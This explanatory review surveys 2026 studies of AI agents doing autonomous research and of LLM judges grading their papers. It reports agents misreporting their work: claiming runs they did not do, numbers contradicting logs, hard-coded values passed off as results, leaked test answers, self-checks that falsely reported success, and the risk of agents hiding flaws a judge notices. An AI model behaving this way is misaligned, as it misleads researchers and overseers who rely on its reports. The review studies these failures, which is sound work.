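Two rejections are very little evidence about how often agents succeed. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time, and two failures rule out only success rates above about 78% at 95% confidence. Two human submissions to NeurIPS picked at random would also both be rejected more often than not. The low scores and the logs are more informative than the count, because the scores show that the papers were far from acceptable and the logs show why.

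*ResearchGym* (2026) found similar weaknesses across a larger number of runs, on research tasks with automatic scoring. An agent based on GPT-5 improved on the starting solutions it was given in only one of 15 attempts. It was impatient, managed its time badly and was overconfident in weak hypotheses. But one of its runs beat the solution in a paper that a leading conference had highlighted. A study with one or two runs per question could easily miss a success this rare.

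#### The graders

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Africa wrote, in a side comment he said he would leave out of a review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that the authors graded the attempts only after the submissions existed, so they could have adapted their standards to what they saw. Africa and Nguyen also co-authored the evaluation, and its core team includes well-known sceptics about runaway AI progress, as the team discloses.

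These biases probably didn't decide the outcome. The AI reviewers had no competing paper and raised many of the same objections. Anyone can also check that a paper is too long or draws a general conclusion from six attempts. Bias would matter more if an agent produced a borderline paper. A future study could give a capable researcher from a neighbouring field the same question and six days, then have outside specialists grade both papers without knowing who wrote which. This would also show how much of the failure was due to the deadline, since the original authors worked for months.

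#### The scaffold and the repeat run

A better scaffold might have prevented some of the failures. The bug in OpenClaw forced the TabPFN agent to restart from its files 14 times and the Personas agent five times, and the agents lost some of their memory of the project with each restart. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story in *Nature*, reports that Cong Lu, one of the AI Scientist's creators, thought the agents had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive scaffold would easily have solved some of their problems. That is plausible for page limits and unspent budgets, which a simple program can check, but less so for the choice of data.

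Kirgis and colleagues tested part of this objection by repeating the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped while it still had time and money, a loop gave it a new review of its paper and set it working again. This time the agent used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and began to scale up a candidate solution only after most of the money had gone. It found a real dataset in which the population had changed, a clear improvement, but its experiments were still too small, it contributed nothing new, and its figures were badly formatted. The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw caused the main failures, though it was only one run and the team reports no author's scores for it.

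#### Newer models and scored tasks

Opus 4.8 is no longer among the strongest models. The team planned to test Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers, and those results could be quite different. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 4.8 with about a third as much computing.

Opus 4.8 roughly matched the best human experts there, but it had a fixed problem and a running score. In the shadow evaluations, it had to decide what would count as an answer and when the evidence was good enough, and it failed to do this well. It still didn't have to choose the question, and Kapoor told *Nature* that the study had not tested research taste in this sense.

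How much this matters for the pace of AI research depends on how much of that research comes with a score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, argues that the slowest part of a project limits its overall speed. If agents did half of a project a hundred times faster and the other half no faster, it would finish only about twice as fast. Kirgis and colleagues concede that rapid progress may not require open-ended research of the kind they tested.

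### Similar tests in other sciences

*Real science is harder than benchmarks* (Ahmed et al., 2026) used a related method at about the same time. As Kirgis and colleagues describe it, specialised AI systems wrote full papers in the natural sciences, and experts compared them with a published study on the same question. Graders are easier to find this way because they don't have to be the original authors. But an agent might find the published study or have memorised it in training.

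*Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* (Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with that study, also compared autonomous agents with people who used AI as an assistant. It used three problems from medicine and drug design. The autonomous runs mostly failed, but one AI system matched the human expert at predicting drug properties from small datasets.

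Another problem was to predict which patients with inflammatory diseases would not respond to treatment. Kosmos worked for about eight hours and wrote a convincing report that claimed several major discoveries. It had missed two important datasets, and it had tested its predictions on data nearly identical to data it treated as a separate study. That test could not show whether the predictions would hold for new patients. Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT-5.5 suggested suitable datasets but never downloaded them, and Opus 4.8 acknowledged this.

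The researchers then assembled the data themselves, with AI helping to write the code, and gave it to the agents. Each prediction method's score was the chance that it ranked a random patient who responded as more likely to respond than a random patient who didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On groups of patients from studies left out of the training data, the human-led analysis scored 0.61 to 0.63, Kosmos 0.51 and Opus 4.8 about 0.45. Gulluoglu and colleagues think the agents did worse because they tried fewer types of statistical model. That may be right, but trying more models also gives more chances for one to score well by luck, and only 142 patients in the data had known outcomes.

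## Tracing the claims of AI-written papers to their records

The fault in Kosmos's convincing report on inflammatory diseases was in its data, and someone who read only the report might never have looked there. Auditors search for such faults by comparing a finished paper with the code, logs and output files behind it. Suppose an assistant writes that it compared 400 migraine patients and that 60% improved on the drug. An auditor finds the script that made the comparison, checks that it loaded all 400 patients and ran to the end, and looks for the 60% in its output. The script may have dropped 50 patients with incomplete headache diaries, or the 60% may apply only to women. A peer reviewer who sees only the paper has little chance of noticing either problem, because the text would read the same without it.

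### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown*, published in October 2026, combines this kind of audit with a test of whether the research succeeded. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 ideas for follow-ups to their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of these follow-ups. One problem is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, and another is to find a faster way of choosing measurements in automated experiments. About half of the problems have no single score to improve, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

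Each agent got the original paper with its code and data, internet access, a powerful computer and no time limit. If it stopped early, the testers relaunched it and had it check its own work, for up to five rounds. It had to submit a paper, the code and the logs, which the testers graded on three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the paper describes what the agent really did, and its numbers match the logs.
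- **Completeness:** the submission includes every required file, such as a plan written before the final experiments.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up.

Claude Opus 5 drafted the instructions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. The agents knew all the requirements in advance. GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times, and a requirement counted as met only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

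Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and no paper met all three conditions. 114 papers failed on integrity alone. GPT-6 Astra passed on integrity in 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4, while the other six agents never passed. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and none was sufficient.

The table shows the three most common integrity defects. The examples come from the judge's explanations. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) collected some of these explanations in a follow-up study.

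| Defect | Papers affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 | The agent described a term in its model that the final simulation never used |
| Numbers contradict the records | 85 | The agent reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs show 320 |
| The agent claims work it did not do | 68 | The agent reported ten repeat runs, but did nine |

Fraud that looked deliberate was much rarer. Only two papers presented values typed into the code as experimental results. In 23 papers, the agent used data during development that it should have kept for the final test, and in 15 it misreported the results of the method it was trying to beat.

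### How strict the test was

A single failed requirement fails the whole paper. Each paper had about 18 integrity requirements, so an agent that met each one 95% of the time, independently, would pass only about 40% of its papers (0.95¹⁸). This rule lowered the best agents' pass rates most. When a paper had to meet only 90% of the requirements, GPT-6 Astra passed on 13 papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 passed on 9 each. The other six agents still passed on none, because they met only 54–67% of the requirements on average.

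The standard for sufficiency is harder to interpret. A paper needed the top rating on every requirement. For the measurement problem, that meant matching two existing methods with at most half as many measurements on at least four of five test functions. Nobody had solved this problem before, so nobody knows whether such a method exists. An excellent researcher might have failed too, so the lack of any sufficient paper is weaker evidence about the agents than the integrity results are. Completeness depended heavily on record-keeping, and 128 papers lacked adequate files or records. Some of these records help readers judge the research, since a plan written in advance shows whether the agent changed its goal after seeing the results.

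#### The judge

GPT-6 Astra gave the best marks to papers written by the same model. To test for favouritism, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. The table shows the average share of integrity requirements that each judge marked as failed.

| Developer of the agent | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
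| Developers of open models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges put the developers in the same order, so bias in GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to explain OpenAI's lead. But Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity and GPT-6 Astra passed 6, so the total of 21 passes out of 135 could have been much higher with another judge. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though the differences between developers could be due to chance. No human expert reviewed the requirements on which the judges disagreed, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate.

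Each scientist also read three papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of their assessments of whether a paper had met its goal, and it agreed on about 80% of the major weaknesses that the rubrics covered. This is reassuring about the judge's ability to recognise failure, but the study counted agreement with the scientists' criticisms, and a judge that failed every paper would do well on that measure.

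#### The missing human papers

Nobody put human papers through the same audit, and many would probably fail it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis of psychology articles, about half of which contained at least one p-value (a measure of statistical significance) inconsistent with the other numbers reported with it. Human researchers also lose files and misremember how many runs they did. The scientists' original papers would make a good comparison, since the testers already had code and data for them. Without that audit, the 114 failures show that agents' reports are unreliable, but not that they are less reliable than people's.

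### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that contradicts the records might be an invention, or it might be a real result that the agent attached to the wrong claim. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. After they set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, 211 reported results remained:

| What the records show | Numbers |
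|---|---|
| The right source contains the number | 158 |
| The number belongs to something else | 47 |
| No available file supports the number | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values in the wrong place. The team had deliberately sampled more of the easily traced numbers, so it also estimated the share for all the numbers in these papers, which was 81%. In one paper, the agent credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the older method. Another agent reported a standard deviation, which measures how much results vary, as an average error. A third reported that its method needed 1.57 times as many operations of a certain kind, but the closest match in its files was a time of 1.57 seconds for one step. The six numbers with no source in the records may not be invented either, since some came from earlier publications and others may be calculations that the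 agents never saved.

Misattributing a real result can do as much harm as inventing one. A doctor who reads that 60% of patients improved on a drug is equally misled whether the figure is made up or comes from the placebo group. But the two errors have different remedies. An agent that inserts numbers into its paper directly from labelled result files will make fewer mistakes than one that retypes them.

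Misattributed numbers also defeat the most obvious automatic check, which is to search the agent's files for each number. In Alfaqeeh's samples, this check accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. The team therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around matching numbers in the files:

match score = shared words / √(all different words × words around the number in the paper)

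Suppose the words around "60%" in a migraine paper are "drug", "group", "share" and "improved", and the words in a result file's label are "drug", "group", "improved", "month" and "two". The two sets have three words in common out of six different ones, so the score is 3/√(6 × 4), or 0.61. The program requires a score of at least 0.12. It then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, such as 58% and 62%, and certifies the original number only if that number scores higher than all ten. This guards against files with so many similar numbers that almost any value would match.

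Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 were correctly sourced. But it certified only about a third of the correctly sourced numbers in a typical paper, and most of the numbers it didn't certify were also correctly sourced. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check a number more closely, but it isn't evidence of a mistake.

The program uses no language model, so it also provides a check on the judges. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8–17% for the other seven agents. Opus 5.5, one of the seven, averaged 14%. As a judge, GPT-6 Astra had rated Opus 5.5's integrity almost as highly as Sol's, but it examined only two or three requirements about traceable numbers per paper. Opus 5.5 may have got its headline numbers right while keeping poor track of the rest, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues would need to label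 more of its numbers to confirm this. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because the program could check only four of its papers.

### A record for every number

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, describes a much larger experiment that followed 936 agents for twelve weeks. Maier (2026) writes in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 35 human laboratories gave the agents hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. As they worked, they also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them.

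When agents recalculated headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This is a much better result than in *Into the Unknown*, though agents did the checking and Maier does not report how many claims they tested. A recalculation also can't show that an experiment was sound, because the numbers from a flawed experiment can match the files perfectly. One agent editor read the code behind three papers and found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to verify, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

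After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study and found that answers had leaked into the test. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

Agents that reviewed only the text did much worse. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions discussed the problem. Their criticisms were useful mainly as suggestions for what to test. A guest editor turned 276 of the criticisms into programs and ran the programs on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

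The agents also often misinterpreted their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed. The same mistake in the small migraine trial would be to conclude that the drug does nothing, when the data are also compatible with a large benefit. Some agents plotted thousands of errors caused by a limit on their network requests and presented them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

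Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. The claim about rigour rests on ratings by two Gemini models of 202 agent papers and 202 matched human papers. On a ten-point scale, the agent papers scored 2.0 points higher for rigour and 0.4 lower for novelty. But the agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results, and papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The raters also saw only the text, so they were poor judges of whether the experiments were sound.

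The evidence on new concepts is stronger. Of the agents' 125 main studies in their most popular field, 20% introduced a new method, benchmark or other concept, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour new methods, so the gap with ordinary human papers may be smaller.

### How unsound work comes to look sound

A human author may need weeks to write a clear paper with tidy figures, so readers reasonably take polish as a sign of care. Agents can write a polished paper quickly whether or not the experiments worked. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 1.3 hours for a whole project. Agents can also review papers cheaply. The agents' journal in the 936-agent study handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, about four cents each.

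Agents tend to test whatever is easy to test, so they miss mistakes they should catch. *Into the Unknown* examined the logs of 64 projects and found lenient self-checks in 58. One agent confirmed that its paper compiled without errors and contained no unfinished passages, then reported that every check had passed. It later found that a table listed only 17 of the 27 features its method used. When it read the paper from start to finish, it found nine substantial errors that its automated searches had missed.

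A check can also miss a mistake when it relies on the same record that contains the mistake. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then used that program's list to check whether everything had finished, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete. Fable 5 kept relying on the check in later reviews.

Projects that ran longer had lower integrity scores, but only because the weaker agents tended to be slower. For any given agent, a project's length had no clear relationship to its score.

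#### Selecting the judge's mistakes

Developers often use another model to filter AI-written work, and agents revise their papers until a reviewer is satisfied. This removes some bad work but leaves whatever the model or reviewer fails to recognise. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured such errors by asking Opus 5.5 to check numbers they had labelled. It accepted 95% of the correctly sourced numbers and 36% of the rest.

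Suppose a judge of whole papers is equally reliable, and an agent writes 100 drafts. The share of sound work among the accepted drafts depends on how many were sound to begin with:

| Sound drafts out of 100 | Sound drafts accepted | Unsound drafts accepted | Unsound share of accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 71 | 9 | 11% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 32 | 77% |
| 1 | 1 | 36 | 97% |

The judge is useful on easy problems, where it cuts the share of unsound papers from 25% to 11%. On hard problems, most of the papers it accepts are wrong because sound papers are rare, just as most alarms are false when errors are rare.

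Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose an agent works on 100 questions, has a 10% chance of writing a sound draft each time, and may submit up to five drafts per question. Each draft has a 42% chance of acceptance, so a reader would see an accepted paper on 93 of the 100 questions (1 − 0.58⁵). About 72 of those papers would be unsound, compared with 32 if the agent had submitted only one draft per question.

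This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes on different drafts are independent. If the judge always recognises a certain flaw, rewriting the paper around it won't help. But an agent that reads the judge's comments can learn which flaws the judge notices and hide or remove only those, which would make the accepted papers worse than the table suggests.

Picking the highest-scoring draft has a similar effect. Suppose a judge's score is the draft's true quality plus a random error, each with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 drafts will score about 2.6 points above average, but only half of that lead will be due to quality. If quality has a standard deviation of only half a point, as might happen when one model writes all the drafts, the winner will lead by about 2.1 points, with only 0.4 due to quality and the rest to the judge's error.

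Adding a judge that makes different mistakes can reduce this effect. Opus 5.5 and the matching program both accepted 52 of the 129 numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used to develop their methods, and 51 of those 52 were correctly sourced.

### Mathematics and machine-checked proofs

If a judge never accepted unsound work, an agent could submit a million drafts without getting a false result through. Mathematics has something close to such a judge in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Someone first has to translate both the theorem and its proof into Lean, and mathematicians still have to read any argument that hasn't been translated.

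Google DeepMind's *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (January 2026) shows how much work that can leave for experts. The study covered 700 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and a website listed as open. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an AI system screened answers written in ordinary language, and human experts then evaluated them. Only 13 problems got a valid answer. Five of those answers seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the system solved four problems on its own.

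A correct proof may also answer a different question from the one the mathematician meant to ask. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how AI systems produced a Lean proof for a problem whose wording on the website was vague. According to the paper, this is the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution found. Lean could confirm that the proof was valid, but people had to decide which version of the problem Erdős had intended.

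By October 2026, OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three within a day because of errors. These withdrawals can't be used to calculate an error rate, since nobody could have read all the manuscripts that quickly.

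*OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that some of the results had no formal proof, and that OpenAI warned in its notes that these might contain errors. Formal proofs matter here because OpenAI published results on only about 9% of the problems it tried. When so few attempts succeed, a judge that accepted 36% of wrong proofs would accept more wrong proofs than right ones, while Lean would reject all the wrong ones.

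Readers still have to check that the theorem proved in Lean is the one stated in the paper. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes a gap between the two in an OpenAI preprint about how fast computers can multiply matrices (tables of numbers). In such a case, the Lean proof can be correct without establishing everything the preprint states. A correct proof may also not help anyone understand why the theorem is true. Torres reports that mathematicians have started a joint project to work out a readable argument from one machine-checked proof that nobody yet understands.

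Experimental science has no equivalent of Lean, the program that checks mathematical proofs. In a trial of a headache drug, a program can confirm that 60% of the patients in the data file improved and that the paper reports the same figure, but not that the patients kept honest diaries, that the doctors didn't know who was taking the drug, or that counting headaches was the right way to measure improvement.
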